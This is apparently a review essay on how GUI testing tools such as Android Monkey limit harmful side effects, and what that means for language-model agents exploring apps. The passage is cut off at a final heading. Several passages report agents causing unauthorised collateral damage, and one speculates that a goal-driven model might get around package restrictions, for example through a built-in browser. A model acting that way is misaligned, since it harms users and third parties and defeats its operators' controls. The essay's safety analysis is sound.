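# Lessons from automated GUI testing and random app fuzzing for agent exploration

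## How testing tools and language-model agents explore an app

Most people operate software through a graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen. A program can also operate an app by sending it the same taps and keystrokes a person would. Software developers have used such programs, called GUI testing tools, since the 1980s to find faults without testing every button by hand. In the last few years, researchers have begun to do something similar with agents, which are programs in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) decides what to do next. The agent explores an unfamiliar app to collect knowledge for later tasks.

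In an unfamiliar app, random testing tools and language-model agents are both explorers, programs that act in an app to discover what it does. Exploring also changes things, because an explorer that tries every button will eventually press Send and Delete. Testers have had decades to find methods of limiting the damage, but it is much less settled how many of those methods still work when a language model picks the buttons.

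### The exploration loop

A tester learns rather little from pressing every button once. As Arnatovich and Wang (2018) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated Techniques for Functional GUI Testing*, the effect of an action can depend on the app's internal state, outside conditions and the exact sequence of actions before it. For instance, a Send button may do nothing until someone types a message. Explorers therefore work through long sequences of actions by repeating a short loop.

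*Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for websites. The explorer reads the current page's underlying code, a screenshot or both. It checks whether it has seen the page before, then chooses and performs an action, such as clicking or typing text. It records the new page that appears and repeats the cycle until time runs out or nothing seems left to try. The loop for phone apps is almost the same. *LLM-Guided Scenario-based GUI Testing* (2025) divides it into observation, decision-making, execution, inspection of the result and recording, so checking each action's result is a separate stage.

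Familiar screens can be hard to recognise because their contents change. A contact list, for example, looks slightly different each time somebody adds a name. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Explorer* that an explorer can get stuck in an endless loop if it treats every version as a new screen. But if it treats too many different screens as the same, it skips functions it has never tried.

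The contents of the record vary. A tester may need only a crash log. The explorer that Zhao and colleagues built keeps a map of screens and marks each action on it as unexplored, explored or "ineffective". An action is marked "ineffective" if it leaves the app on what the explorer counts as the same screen, even though it can still change something elsewhere.

### Three ways of choosing an action

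The crudest way to choose actions is at random. In *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, Miller, Cooksey and Moore (2006) sent random key presses, clicks, drags and scrolls to thirty Mac applications. Each run had 100,000 of these events, a twentieth of a second apart. Twenty of the applications crashed and two more hung. Before clicking, the tool checked only that the random point was inside one of the target application's windows; it did not interpret what was on the screen. Monkey, Google's random tester for Android phones, works in much the same way. Random tools waste many of their actions on blank or inactive parts of the screen.

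Other tools choose actions using a model of the app, which here means a map built during the run, not a language model. Crawljax, a website crawler that researchers often use as a baseline, maps each distinct page and tries its untested elements. When none remain, it goes to a page that still has some, and it stops once the whole map appears complete. Some newer tools keep the map but replace the fixed order with reinforcement learning, which makes them more likely to repeat clicks that revealed new pages and less likely to repeat clicks that keep revealing nothing. Liu and colleagues put these tools in a separate category, but for limiting damage they belong with Crawljax because they still favour actions that lead to new pages.

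A language-model explorer uses a language model to choose each action. The model receives a screenshot or description of the screen, usually with a record of its earlier actions, and outputs the next one. The explorer that Liu and colleagues built for their comparison uses two models. One looks at the screenshot and describes the element to press, and the other converts that description into a position on the screen.

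In half-hour runs on six web applications, that explorer exercised 49% of the code branches on average, about the same as Crawljax, while the best reinforcement-learning tool managed 58%. In most runs it performed fewer than 300 actions, a third or a quarter as many as the other tools. But on four of the six applications it reached most of the pages furthest from the starting point, and it needed fewer steps to get there. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and reach on 20 Android apps. DroidAgent, which uses language models to plan and choose actions, took 19 seconds per action against 0.79 for Monkey, but in two hours it reached 60% of the apps' screens, compared with 31% for Monkey and 29% for GPTDroid, another language-model explorer. The models in these comparisons, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so the coverage figures are probably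 a poor guide to what a current model would reach.

Slower exploration does not necessarily mean fewer side effects. A random tool seldom completes a form, because it would have to type something valid into the right box. Language models are good at this, and Zhao and colleagues observed theirs filling boxes with plausible usernames, phone numbers and email addresses. So although a language-model explorer takes fewer actions, it probably finishes more of what it starts, including sending messages. This is an inference from how the tools work, since neither study counted completed transactions.

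The three methods can also be combined. Zhao and colleagues' explorer uses a language model to group similar buttons and write text, then picks at random among the actions it has not yet tried. It reached 65% of the screens, close to the 67% that human volunteers reached.

### What the exploration is for

Testers run an explorer to find faults, and they usually measure its progress by coverage, the share of an app's code or screens that the run has reached. However, Liu and colleagues found no strong correlation between coverage and faults. Miller and colleagues used a simpler standard. They counted only crashes and hangs, so a program passed if it kept running, even if it produced nonsense.

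Agents explore an app to gain knowledge they can use later. In an early example, *AppAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the agent explored apps including Gmail and Telegram, compared the screen before and after each action, and wrote notes on what each element did. It completed 73.3% of its test tasks with the notes and 48.9% without them. Later projects store the knowledge in other forms. *ScreenSearch* (2026) turns exploration into a reusable graph of screens, actions and outcomes, using data from 5,524 virtual-machine hours in 11 applications. In *PhoneCLI*, Jiang, Xu and Huang (2026) compile the knowledge into commands, each of which takes an agent straight to one screen. They credit Android testing tools for their method of working through an app systematically, but say their goal is reusable navigation rather than test coverage.

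*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition of this kind of exploration. The agent gets a fixed number of steps and no task, then summarizes what happened for later use. Its score is the fraction of listed checkpoints (places, usable objects, hidden rules) that it discovered. The researchers also train agents on this score, because agents trained only to complete tasks tended to explore narrowly and repeat themselves. Their experiments used simulations, such as a household and a crafting game, where a bad move harms nobody.

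Coverage and checkpoint scores don't deduct points for a sent message or a lost file. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the general problem with an agent that knocks over a vase. An objective that deals with one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but may not be able to foresee every possible disruption. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had the same difficulty when grading agents on websites. They could not write scoring criteria that covered every unrequested item in a shopping basket, so they added a separate check of the finished run to look for such things.

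### Side effects, collateral damage and state pollution

Suppose an explorer is operating a messaging app on someone's phone. In one run, it sends a message to a real contact, turns off notifications and deletes a half-written draft.

All of these are side effects, meaning changes an explorer causes incidentally while finding out what the buttons do or reaching the code behind them. For either purpose, a message it sent did not need to be delivered.

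Collateral damage is a side effect that harms someone or something outside the exploration run. The message counts if it confuses or alarms the contact, and the deleted draft counts if the phone's owner meant to finish it. If a tester had written the draft for the explorer to use, deleting it would still be a side effect, but not collateral damage, because nobody would have lost anything.

State pollution occurs when changes left behind by one run alter the behaviour or result of a later run. For example, if one run turns off notifications and the next checks whether an incoming message triggers an alert, no alert appears, and the tester looks for a fault that does not exist. With a language-model explorer, the error can also affect later tasks, because the agent may record that the app has no alerts and rely on that note.

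A single change can be both collateral damage and state pollution. The owner of the silenced phone may miss something urgent, and the stray message changes the list of conversations the next run starts with. Pollution may also have no immediate effect. In *Reliable Testing*, a study of ordinary software tests, Gyori, Shi and colleagues (2015) count a test as polluting if it changes shared state that a later test could depend on, even if no existing test does.

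*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "collateral damage" as any change the user did not authorise, whether or not it causes harm. Its benchmark counts all the changes an agent made except those the user permitted and a few bookkeeping changes. Of 2,211 runs by 11 language models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, 15.2% involved collateral damage, and in about half of those cases people outside the workspace could see it. This method suits an agent with a specific task, but it is hard to apply when the instruction is as broad as the one in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025), which tells an agent to explore an app "exhaustively". Read literally, that authorises the agent to press every button in the app. Harm is a more useful criterion for exploration, though it is harder to measure, and a count of unauthorised changes should not be treated as a count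 of harms.

### Where the effects land

Sorting side effects by where they end up is useful because a remedy that works in one place may do nothing in another. The deleted draft is a change in the app. The notification setting may belong to the app or to the phone. If it belongs to the phone, the change is on the device, as are changes to files and network settings. The sent message leaves a copy on a server and reaches another person, who may read it.

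*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) makes a coarser division, separating changes to the operating system, such as deleting a file, from changes an agent makes through an application, such as sending an unwanted message or altering an account. The second group is too broad here because it includes both a changed preference and a message that someone else has received. The classification in *From Interaction to Impact*, by Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), is more useful here. It separates the effects of taps in a phone app into effects on the interface, on the user and on other users. The researchers added the category of other users only after workshops with specialists, who also persuaded them that "reversible" was too simple a label. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message for only two minutes, and reversing an action can leave traces, such as an editing history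 or a confirmation email.

Effects that don't show on the screen are also easier to miss. *MobileExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that tries out branches of an app and then returns to where it was. It presses Back once for each step forward and compares the screen with the one it started from. If they differ, it goes to the home screen and replays its earlier steps. This restores the agent's place in the app but doesn't undo a message sent along the way, and if the replayed steps included pressing Send, the contact might get a second message.

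*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. In 42% of the reports, there was harm outside the project the agent was working on. Some of that harm could not be undone, such as when a password was leaked.

### Three questions for each practice

Testers' remedies range from blocking a few keys to building a copy of a whole service, and most predate language-model explorers. Asking three questions shows what each remedy depends on.

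The person running the explorer can adopt some practices alone, but others require the app's developer to write code that recognises a tester, or a server's operator to treat test traffic differently. A company that tests its own product can arrange all of this, but someone who sends an agent into another company's app usually cannot.

A restriction that works on a random testing tool may not work on a language-model agent. Miller and colleagues stopped their random tool from pressing Q, M or Escape together with the Command key, so that it would not quit or minimise the application under test or log the user out. The tool had no goal that quitting would have served, so it could have found another way out only by luck. A language model pursuing a goal might look for a way around the restriction.

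A tester can run an app on an emulator, a software copy of a phone, and delete the copy afterwards along with any changes the explorer made to it. Deleting the copy doesn't undo effects outside the device, such as a record on a server or a message on a contact's phone. A practice has to deal with those effects separately or act before the message is sent.

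## Android Monkey, its package limits and the isUserAMonkey flag

### The Macintosh Monkey and its Quit problem

In 1983 Steve Capps, a programmer on Apple's original Macintosh team, wrote a small random testing tool called the Monkey. The team was short of memory, and Andy Hertzfeld recalls in *Monkey Lives* that applications had only about 90 kilobytes to work in. MacPaint, the drawing program, needed three screen-sized buffers, so it was always close to running out, and the sequences of actions that made it crash were hard to reproduce.

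Capps already had code that replayed recorded mouse and keyboard events to run automatic demonstrations on a Macintosh tutorial disc. He used it to feed random clicks and drags to whichever application was open, and later set a certain share of the events to be menu commands. The team thought that running all night would be a good test for an application, but most runs lasted no more than 20 minutes, even without a crash, because the Monkey always eventually selected Quit.

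Bill Atkinson, another member of the team, proposed a flag called MonkeyLives, a true-or-false value at a fixed address in memory. While it was true, MacPaint and other applications disabled Quit and anything else the team wanted the Monkey to avoid. The Monkey could then run all night or longer. A test flag is a setting like this, which software can check to see whether an automated tester is operating it.

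Miller and colleagues dealt with the same problem in 2006 by making their tool skip the key combination for Quit, which worked on other companies' applications unmodified. MonkeyLives required each application to check the flag, which was easy at Apple in 1983 because the tool's programmers worked with the applications' programmers. The flag also let an application's own programmers switch off commands that an outsider would not have known to avoid. Both measures were there to protect the test, since quitting MacPaint did no other harm.

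### How Android Monkey works

Android Monkey is a separate program, made by Google. A developer types a command with the number of events to send, and Monkey sends them to a phone or an emulator. Patel, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Random Testing for Android*, list the default mix:

| Event | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Arrow keys (up, down, left, right) | 25% |
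| Touch at a single point | 15% |
| Trackball movements, sometimes with a click at the end | 15% |
| Menu button or centre button | 15% |
| Any other event | 13% |
| Drag across the screen | 10% |
| System keys, such as Home, Back, Call, End Call and Volume | 2% |
| Switch to a different app | 2% |
| Pinch or zoom | 2% |
| Flip open the keyboard | 1% |

The event mix dates from the era of phones with trackballs and sliding keyboards. *MonkeySourceRandom.java* in the Android 1.5 source code already has the same figures for touches, drags and trackball movements. Testers can change most of the shares with command-line options.

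Google's Android Developers site describes two more Monkey settings. The throttle is a fixed delay between events. Without one, Monkey sends events as fast as it can. The seed is a starting number for the random generator, and two runs with the same seed produce the same sequence of events.

Repeating the same events can produce a different result. If the first run deleted a draft or stopped on a settings page, identical touches in the second run may land on different buttons. A tester who discovers damage and replays the run to find the event responsible can rely on the replay only if the device starts in the same state as it did the first time.

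Monkey does not restore the device's earlier state after a run. After a normal run, it leaves the apps it opened running, and the device stays in whatever state the last event produced. The Android Developers documentation lists an option that stops an app after an error, but none that restores a setting or a file. One debugging option also leaves behind profiling reports of about five megabytes.

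Testers therefore had to find their own remedies. Patel and colleagues destroyed the emulator after Monkey finished with each app and created a new one, to avoid side effects between runs. A Google engineer instead changed the order of Android's compatibility tests, which check whether a device runs Android apps properly. The May 2013 code change, *rename monkey package to run it last* (keunyoung, 2013), moved Monkey to the end because it might rotate the screen and cause "other problems". It also set the share of rotation events to zero. Running Monkey last protects the other tests in the batch, but Monkey still alters the device, and someone has to reset it before the next batch.

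### What the package restriction covers

By default, Monkey can open any app on the device. The tester can use the -p option to limit it to specific apps, listed by package name, which Android uses to identify each installed app. Monkey then blocks attempts to move to any other package.

The block applies to activities, which are roughly the separate screens of an app. A testing interface in the source code of AICP, a modified version of Android, shows how such a block can work. Before Android opens or returns to an activity, it passes the request to a controller program, which can allow or reject it. The controller receives the package name, so a rule such as "only the mail app" is simple to write. The controller gets no request when a button press leaves the app on the same screen.

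A package restriction can keep an explorer out of the phone's banking app while it tests a messaging app, but it doesn't stop the explorer from pressing Send in the messaging app. It also doesn't limit what the app does over the network, so a message sent from an allowed screen still leaves the phone. The restriction probably also allows web pages that open in the app's built-in browser, because the phone is still showing the same package.

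Some apps also rely on other apps. If an app opens the phone's contacts app so that people can choose a contact, the tester has to add the contacts app to the list of allowed packages. The option admits whole packages, so Monkey may then be able to edit or delete contacts as well as choose one. A second option, -c, restricts Monkey to activities in certain categories, but developers assign those categories for other reasons, and they don't distinguish safe screens from dangerous ones.

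Package limits also don't cover parts of the system interface. In *An Empirical Comparison between Monkey Testing and Human Testing*, Mohammed, Cai and Meng (2019) found that Monkey often opened the system settings shortcuts panel and changed settings there. They don't say whether they set a package restriction. It might not have made a difference, because the panel slides down over whichever app is open and Android doesn't treat it as an ordinary activity. Testers therefore can't rely on -p to keep the network connection on.

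The restriction should transfer fairly well to language-model explorers. Its main advantage is that the operating system enforces it, so a rejected activity does not open even if the model ignores an instruction such as "stay in the mail app". The person running the explorer can also set it up without the app developer's help, at least on a device where they have access to Android's testing functions.

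But a language model might get around the block, for instance through the built-in browser, or misinterpret it. If it presses Share and nothing opens, it could write in its notes that the Share button is broken. Telling the model that the move was blocked would prevent this mistake, but it would also reveal a restriction to work around.

### The chance of pressing a harmful button

A small calculation gives an idea of the risk that remains inside an allowed app. Suppose the app has a harmful button, such as one that sends a message to a real person. Assume the button is always visible and fills 1% of the screen, 15% of events are touches, and each touch lands at a random point, independent of the others.

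Out of 500 events, about 75 will be touches. Each has a 99% chance of missing the button, so the chance that all of them miss is 0.99 multiplied by itself 75 times, or about 47%. The chance of at least one hit is

1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53%

A run of 5,000 events includes about 750 touches, which raises the chance of at least one hit to 99.95%. It would average seven or eight hits, so the same person might get several messages.

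A run of 500 events is very short. When Patel and colleagues ran Monkey without a delay on 15 popular apps, it sent an average of 7,513 events over an average of 85 seconds before the app crashed. At that rate, 500 events take about six seconds. A throttle would give a person watching more time to intervene, but it wouldn't change the chance for a given number of events unless the delay altered what was on the screen.

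If the harmful button is on the screen only a tenth of the time, and touches are spread evenly over the run, the chance of hitting it falls to about 7% for 500 events and 53% for 5,000. A confirmation box lowers the chance further, because a second touch has to land on the right spot before another event closes the box. But the calculation leaves out trackball clicks and presses of the centre button, which can also activate things.

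The chance of a hit depends heavily on the mix of events. If a tester raises the share of touches to 75%, 500 events contain about 375 touches and the chance of a hit rises from 53% to almost 98%. Patel and colleagues tried this share for reasons unrelated to safety and found that it did not improve coverage, so at least in their apps, the extra touches would have added risk for no benefit.

A language-model explorer does not touch random points, so this arithmetic does not apply to it. An explorer working through a list of untried buttons will press Send when it gets there, however small the button is, and may then cross it off the list. The first press is therefore close to certain if the run is long enough, but a long series of repeated presses is less likely than with Monkey.

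### The emergency call

Google ran Monkey on real phones in what its staff called the monkey lab. A team member named Bruce had expanded the lab from seven devices to more than 400. One day he walked in and heard a voice asking, "What's your emergency?" One of the phones had called 911. The story comes from *Androids* (Haase, 2022), a history of the Android team that draws on conversations Haase recorded with its members. An online discussion in which lawgimenez took part reproduces the passage.

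Dianne Hackborn, an engineer on the Android team, responded by adding a function called isUserAMonkey(), which returns true if Monkey is operating the device. An app can call it before doing something risky, to prevent Monkey from, for example, dialling the phone or resetting the device.

The passage doesn't say when the call happened or how the phone dialed. Monkey may have pressed the system key that starts a call, or a random touch may have hit an emergency button. rumpl (2010), in *monkey*, a joke app that tells users whether they are monkeys, mentions finding isUserAMonkey in the developer kit for Android 2.2, which Google announced on 20 May 2010. If Haase has the order of events right, the call happened before then.

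The account of Monkey calling an emergency number is one person's recollection, published more than a decade later, but it describes a real harm. An emergency operator had to answer a call from a phone that nobody was using, and resetting the phone would not have undone that harm to someone outside the test. Restricting Monkey to certain packages might have helped if the phone had opened a separate dialling app, but not if Monkey was testing the dialler itself.

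Android also seems to have had a cruder test flag. In the older code, Monkey set a system property to true when it started and cleared it when it finished. Google's *Set ro.monkey if it's not set yet*, an undated change, replaces this with a property called ro.monkey and removes the step that cleared it. Android allows software to set a property whose name begins with "ro." only once between restarts, so ro.monkey would have stayed set after Monkey finished. Someone who then tested an app by hand on that phone could have found some of its functions disabled for no apparent reason, which would be state pollution caused by the safety measure itself.

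### What the flag prevents

A test flag has no effect unless software checks it. Three changes Guang Zhu made to Android's code illustrate such checks.

Zhu's *do not allow monkey to flip OEM unlock flag* stops Monkey from changing the setting that controls whether someone may unlock the bootloader, the program that starts the phone's operating system. Unlocking it allows a person to install different system software. If Monkey tries to change the setting, the request ends without changing anything or giving an error message.

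The second change, Zhu's *Prevent monkey from changing adoptable storage settings*, restricts who can "adopt" a memory card, which means erasing it and using it as part of the phone's internal storage. Android normally lets the phone's administrator do this. After the change, it also requires that the user is not a monkey.

*Monkey should not be allowed to switch USB mode* (Zhu) added a check to the dialog where a person chooses what a USB connection is for. If Monkey selects an option, the dialog closes as it would for a person, but the USB mode doesn't change. A tester would want this because many test setups control the phone over the USB cable.

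Two of the three changes carry bug numbers, so someone had probably reported a problem, but none of them describes an incident. They are good evidence of what Android's engineers wanted to prevent, but weaker evidence that Monkey had actually erased a card or unlocked a phone. They also suggest that engineers had to protect these settings one at a time, which left Monkey able to change any dangerous setting nobody had thought of.

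The flag was originally only for Monkey. Adam Momtaz, in *Allow for setting test type as a monkey*, extended it to other testing tools by adding setRunAsMonkey() to UiAutomation, the part of Android that lets a test program read the screen and operate apps. The documentation gives calling 911 and posting on public forums as examples of actions that apps can then avoid. Only the emergency call example has a story behind it. The flag is off by default, so a tester has to know about it and turn it on.

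Google's *Fix for shell uiautomator to support monkey flag* turns the flag on in a related tool for writing test scripts. It does this by attaching a controller of the kind that can reject activities, but this one accepts them all. So the flag and the package restriction are separate protections, and a test can have either without the other. According to the older documentation in the same change, apps "may choose" not to submit anything when they see the flag, so obeying it is voluntary.

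### What happened in studies of real apps

If Monkey easily causes harm outside the device, one might expect reports of it from researchers who have run it on popular apps. Mohammed and colleagues ran it on five apps, including Amazon, Twitter and the calling and messaging app Viber. Each app got five runs of between 15 minutes and an hour, for a total of twelve and a half hours across all five apps. They report no purchases, posts, messages or calls.

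This is weak evidence that none occurred. To compare Monkey with eight human testers, the researchers recorded which kinds of event each triggered, such as a button click or a change in the phone's status. Such a log can include Monkey's click without showing that a person's phone rang as a result. The researchers also don't say whether the apps were logged in to accounts that could buy or post anything.

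On Viber's contacts screen, Monkey did as well as the human testers because almost every pixel belonged to something clickable and it could press things in any order. This gives some reason for concern, because a screen full of real contacts would be a bad place to press at random. In the game Candy Crush, by contrast, Monkey had trouble even starting, because it first had to press Play.

Patel and colleagues ran Monkey on several apps, including WhatsApp, Facebook and Skype, until each one crashed. WhatsApp crashed after 14,768 events and Skype after 17,435. Patel and colleagues do not report any effects on other people. They also found that Monkey could not compose an email in the email app K-9 Mail, which limited how much of the app it reached but also made the app much safer to test.

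Monkey is less likely to cause harm because it is bad at operating apps, but a language-model explorer has little of that protection. Even if Monkey caused no harm in these two studies, the lack of reported harm is a poor guide to what a language-model explorer would do in the same apps.

### The flag with a language-model explorer

Anyone running a language-model explorer on Android can turn on the monkey flag through UiAutomation. This takes almost no effort and seems worth doing to protect system settings. For the settings that Android itself protects, the flag should work as well as it does for Monkey, because the checks don't depend on how the explorer chooses its actions.

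The isUserAMonkey flag is much less certain to be useful in other companies' apps. A messaging company that tests its own app with Monkey has a reason to check the flag, but one that doesn't may never have heard of the function, and its app will send messages as usual. The explorer's operator cannot tell from the screen whether an app checks the flag. Pressing Send with the flag on would reveal this, but it would also send a message if the app has no check.

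The flag also goes to the app rather than the explorer, so a language model that works from screenshots can't know the flag is on unless someone includes this in its instructions. Telling the model could make matters worse, because a model that believes it is in a test mode might press Send more freely, assuming that nothing will happen, in an app that ignores the flag.

The flag can also mislead an agent that explores in order to learn, and this problem gets worse as more apps respond to the flag. For example, an agent exploring a phone with the flag on might select file transfer in the USB dialog, see the dialog close, and note that this is how to turn on file transfer. The note is correct, but the agent has not seen it work. If it checks, it finds the old mode still selected and may conclude that the dialog does nothing, which is false for ordinary users. It may also never learn that a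 memory card can be adopted, because the flag makes it look like a user without administrator rights.

Software testers accept that code an app skips when isUserAMonkey returns true goes untested, and they have to test features such as calling and posting some other way. The check can do more harm to a learning agent, which may learn that a button does nothing and then press it carelessly when the flag is off and the action is real.

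One remedy is to store the flag's state with each note, so that a later agent knows which observations came from a modified app. Another is for the app to show what it has held back, for instance with a message saying it would have posted the text if this were not a test. Zhu's three changes do not show what was held back, and they did not need to, since Monkey could not have read such a message.

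### Agents that identify themselves on the web

Web browsers have long had a flag similar to isUserAMonkey(). WebDriver, a standard for controlling browsers with a program, defines a true-or-false property called navigator.webdriver that web pages can read. It is true when such a program is controlling the browser, but the site has to rely on the browser to report it accurately.

A stronger method of identification came into use in 2025. The company behind an agent signs each web request with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature. A site can then verify which company's agent sent the request, and another program can't easily impersonate it. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, took up the method under the name Web Bot Auth.

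A signature identifies an agent better than the monkey flag does, because it reaches the server, while isUserAMonkey() gives an answer only on the phone, and because it shows whose agent is acting. However, the monkey flag means that a test is under way and that the app should avoid doing anything with real consequences. A signature doesn't convey this. A site can use it to admit, slow down or block a particular company's agent, but if an admitted agent presses Buy, the purchase is real.

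That is what most users of an agent want, since they sent it to buy something. An explorer would need to declare its purpose as well as its identity, and the site would need a harmless way to respond. Facebook did this for its own tests by marking their requests so that its servers could recognise them, which was possible because it owned both the tester and the server. When they belong to different companies, the incentives are weaker. A shop gains little from building a pretend checkout for other companies' agents, and it may find it simpler to block any agent that declares that it is exploring, which would give the agents' operators a reason not to declare it.

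## The 2015 comparison of Android testing tools and the cost of a clean start

Starting each run on a clean device needs no help from the app's developer, unlike using a test flag. It also makes a comparison of testing tools fairer, because no tool is affected by what an earlier one left on the device. In *Automated Test Input Generation for Android*, Choudhary, Gorla and Orso (2015) therefore created a new emulator for every run and destroyed it afterwards.

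### Seven tools on 68 apps

Choudhary and colleagues surveyed more than a dozen tools and ran seven. They left out the rest because the tools were unavailable, had a narrower purpose, or needed too much manual work.

| Tool | How it chooses what to do |
|---|---|
| Monkey | Sends random events to the screen |
| Dynodroid | Chooses at random, but favours events the app is ready to respond to |
| PUMA | Explores at random unless a researcher programs another method |
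| GUIRipper | Maps the app's screens and tries the actions on each in turn |
| A3E | Does the same with a coarser map |
| SwiftHand | Maps the app as it goes and tries not to restart it |
| ACTEve | Analyses the app's code to find events that would run untested parts |

All 68 apps were open source, and earlier researchers had used each of them to evaluate at least one tool. Dynodroid's developers had used 52 of them, which may have given their tool an advantage. Each run lasted an hour, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing of tool and app because tools and apps often behave differently from one run to the next. Running every tool on every app this way would have taken 4,760 hours and 4,760 emulators.

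The two random tools, Dynodroid and Monkey, covered the most code on average. ACTEve came next, and A3E, GUIRipper and PUMA covered much less. SwiftHand has no coverage figure because its measuring code conflicted with the researchers', and it also crashed on many of the apps. The random tools' lead surprised Choudhary and colleagues, since random testing had done badly on Java desktop programs.

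All the tools except GUIRipper reached their maximum coverage within five to ten minutes. Monkey waited a fifth of a second between actions, so in the remaining 50 minutes it could have performed up to 15,000 more, each of which risked pressing something harmful, for almost no extra coverage. Longer runs may still find faults, but a tester who only wanted coverage from these tools could have stopped early and avoided most of the risk.

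The tools explored less than 5% of the email client K-9 Mail, which does very little without an email account. *Dynodroid* (Machiry, Tahiliani and Naik, 2013) let a person take over from the machine, for instance to log in. Choudhary and colleagues did not use this option, because it was impractical for so many runs and would have given some tools the benefit of human intelligence. Without an account, the tools also could not send anyone an email from the app.

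### The criticism of the tools

Dynodroid and A3E could partly clean up a device by uninstalling an app and deleting its data. Choudhary and colleagues wanted every tool to do this well enough that testers could reuse a device without distorting the next result, since reusing a device is faster than building a new one.

The 2015 comparison also found that none of the tools dealt with effects outside the device, such as sending email from a valid account or making critical changes with a real social networking account. It argued that a testing tool should have a sandbox to "block operations that may potentially have disruptive effects". Monkey's package restriction and flag already existed, but neither reliably prevents such actions.

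This criticism concerns missing features and does not record any harm. The study was very unlikely to send an unwanted email because its email client had no account. But the researchers also wanted future tools to explore apps like K-9 Mail properly, with an account and some messages already in place. The missing account had kept the email client harmless by accident, and adding one without a sandbox would remove that protection.

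The paper received a most-influential-paper award at a software engineering conference in Seoul in November 2025. The abstract for the award talk by Choudhary, Gorla and Orso (2025) is almost identical to the original and does not mention sandboxing. Undated slides by Choudhary and colleagues list sandboxing and mocking (replacing a real service or device function with a harmless stand-in) as open issues. Some later tools block or replace risky functions, but most work on clean starts has dealt with the device.

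### From reopening an app to wiping a phone

The simplest way to start again is to close the app and reopen it. This gets an explorer out of a dead end but leaves entries in the app's database, as Dong, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Time-travel Testing of Android Apps* (2020).

*Guided GUI Testing of Android Apps with Minimal Restart and Approximate Learning* (Choi, 2017) describes a more thorough restart. The testing program forces the app to stop, clears its private data, deletes the contents of the memory card and opens the app again. It clears the card separately because files an app saves there remain even after someone uninstalls the app. On an emulator, the whole procedure took 30 seconds, while an ordinary input took at most five. None of these steps reverses changes an explorer has made to the phone's own settings, such as silencing it.

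Test Harness Mode, which Google added in Android 10, clears much more. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement Test Harness Mode*, a single command wipes all user data. The phone keeps the security keys that let a computer control it and skips the setup screens, so a test can start without anyone touching the phone. The mode also turns off automatic updates and account syncing, either of which could change the phone during a test. A physical phone can't be replaced after each run the way an emulator can, so this is probably the most useful of these methods for testers who need real hardware.

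Test Harness Mode also sets a flag that apps can read by calling isRunningInUserTestHarness(). Google tells phone makers to use the flag sparingly, for things like skipping setup screens that would interrupt a test, so anyone running an explorer shouldn't expect it to stop a phone call or a purchase.

There is no published time for the wipe, but a comparable operation takes several minutes. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained phone agents on Android devices in the cloud and found that a complete reset, such as reinstalling the system image, took that long. They judged this too slow to do after every task.

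Restoring a snapshot can be much faster than restarting an app, depending on the system. Dong and colleagues restored an entire virtual phone, including its files, databases and simulated sensors, in about nine seconds. That is less than a third of the time Choi needed to restart one app, although the two used different machines and Android versions. GUIRipper also returned to its starting point by restoring an emulator snapshot, but Choudhary and colleagues thought these frequent restarts were probably why it took longer than the other tools to reach its maximum coverage.

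### SwiftHand and the price of restarting

SwiftHand's developers tried to reduce restarts. They noticed that an explorer can reach most screens of an Android app from other screens, for instance by pressing Back, so it seldom needs to restart the app.

SwiftHand searches its map for an untried action that it can reach from the current screen with ordinary inputs. It goes there, performs the action and adds the result to the map. It restarts the app only if it can't reach a suitable action or if the current sequence has become too long. To keep the map small, it treats screens that offer the same actions as one screen until a later result contradicts this, and then rebuilds the map from its records without interacting with the app.

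Choi illustrates the savings with an app that opens with three licence agreements in a row. Pressing No on any of them closes the app. On average, a random tool needs 24 inputs and seven restarts to get past them, which takes about 330 seconds. L*, a standard algorithm that learns a complete and exact map, needs almost 1,200 seconds to map this part of the app, including 870 seconds for restarts. SwiftHand can map it in about 190 seconds.

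In four-hour tests on 18 real apps, the differences were smaller but still substantial. SwiftHand spent an average of 20% of its time restarting, compared with 31% for a random tool and 48% for L*. It covered more code than the random tool on 12 of the apps and about the same amount on the other six.

But fewer restarts also mean that changes last longer. On average, SwiftHand restarted about once every 60 inputs, and the random tool once every nine. If SwiftHand turns off an app's notifications early in a sequence, it may test the altered app for dozens more steps. A faster run can therefore have more state pollution, even if every restart is clean.

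### TimeMachine and saved states

TimeMachine, which Dong and colleagues built on top of Monkey, avoids this trade-off by saving the state of the whole virtual phone. It takes a snapshot when it reaches a new screen and the app runs new code to get there. If 200 events in a row leave it on the same screen, or it keeps returning to a few familiar ones, it restores a saved state that has a good chance of leading to something new, and Monkey continues from there.

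Saving a snapshot took about ten seconds and used about a gigabyte of disk space. TimeMachine restored snapshots an average of 51 times an hour, which at nine seconds each would have taken nearly eight minutes of every hour.

The researchers tested it on the 68 apps from the 2015 study, with five six-hour runs per app. It covered 54% of the code on average and found 199 different crashes. The same tool without saved states covered 47% and found 115 crashes. Another version of Monkey, which reopened the app whenever it got stuck, also covered 47%, only three percentage points more than ordinary Monkey.

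The improvement can't be credited entirely to restoring a clean state, because TimeMachine also chose a promising state to restore, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. Dong and colleagues also found that coverage in many apps was still far from levelling off after three hours, which casts some doubt on stopping after ten minutes. The plateau in 2015 may therefore have had more to do with the tools than with the apps.

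Dong and colleagues did not create accounts either, and no tool in their comparison covered more than 9% of K-9 Mail.

### Servers and recipients

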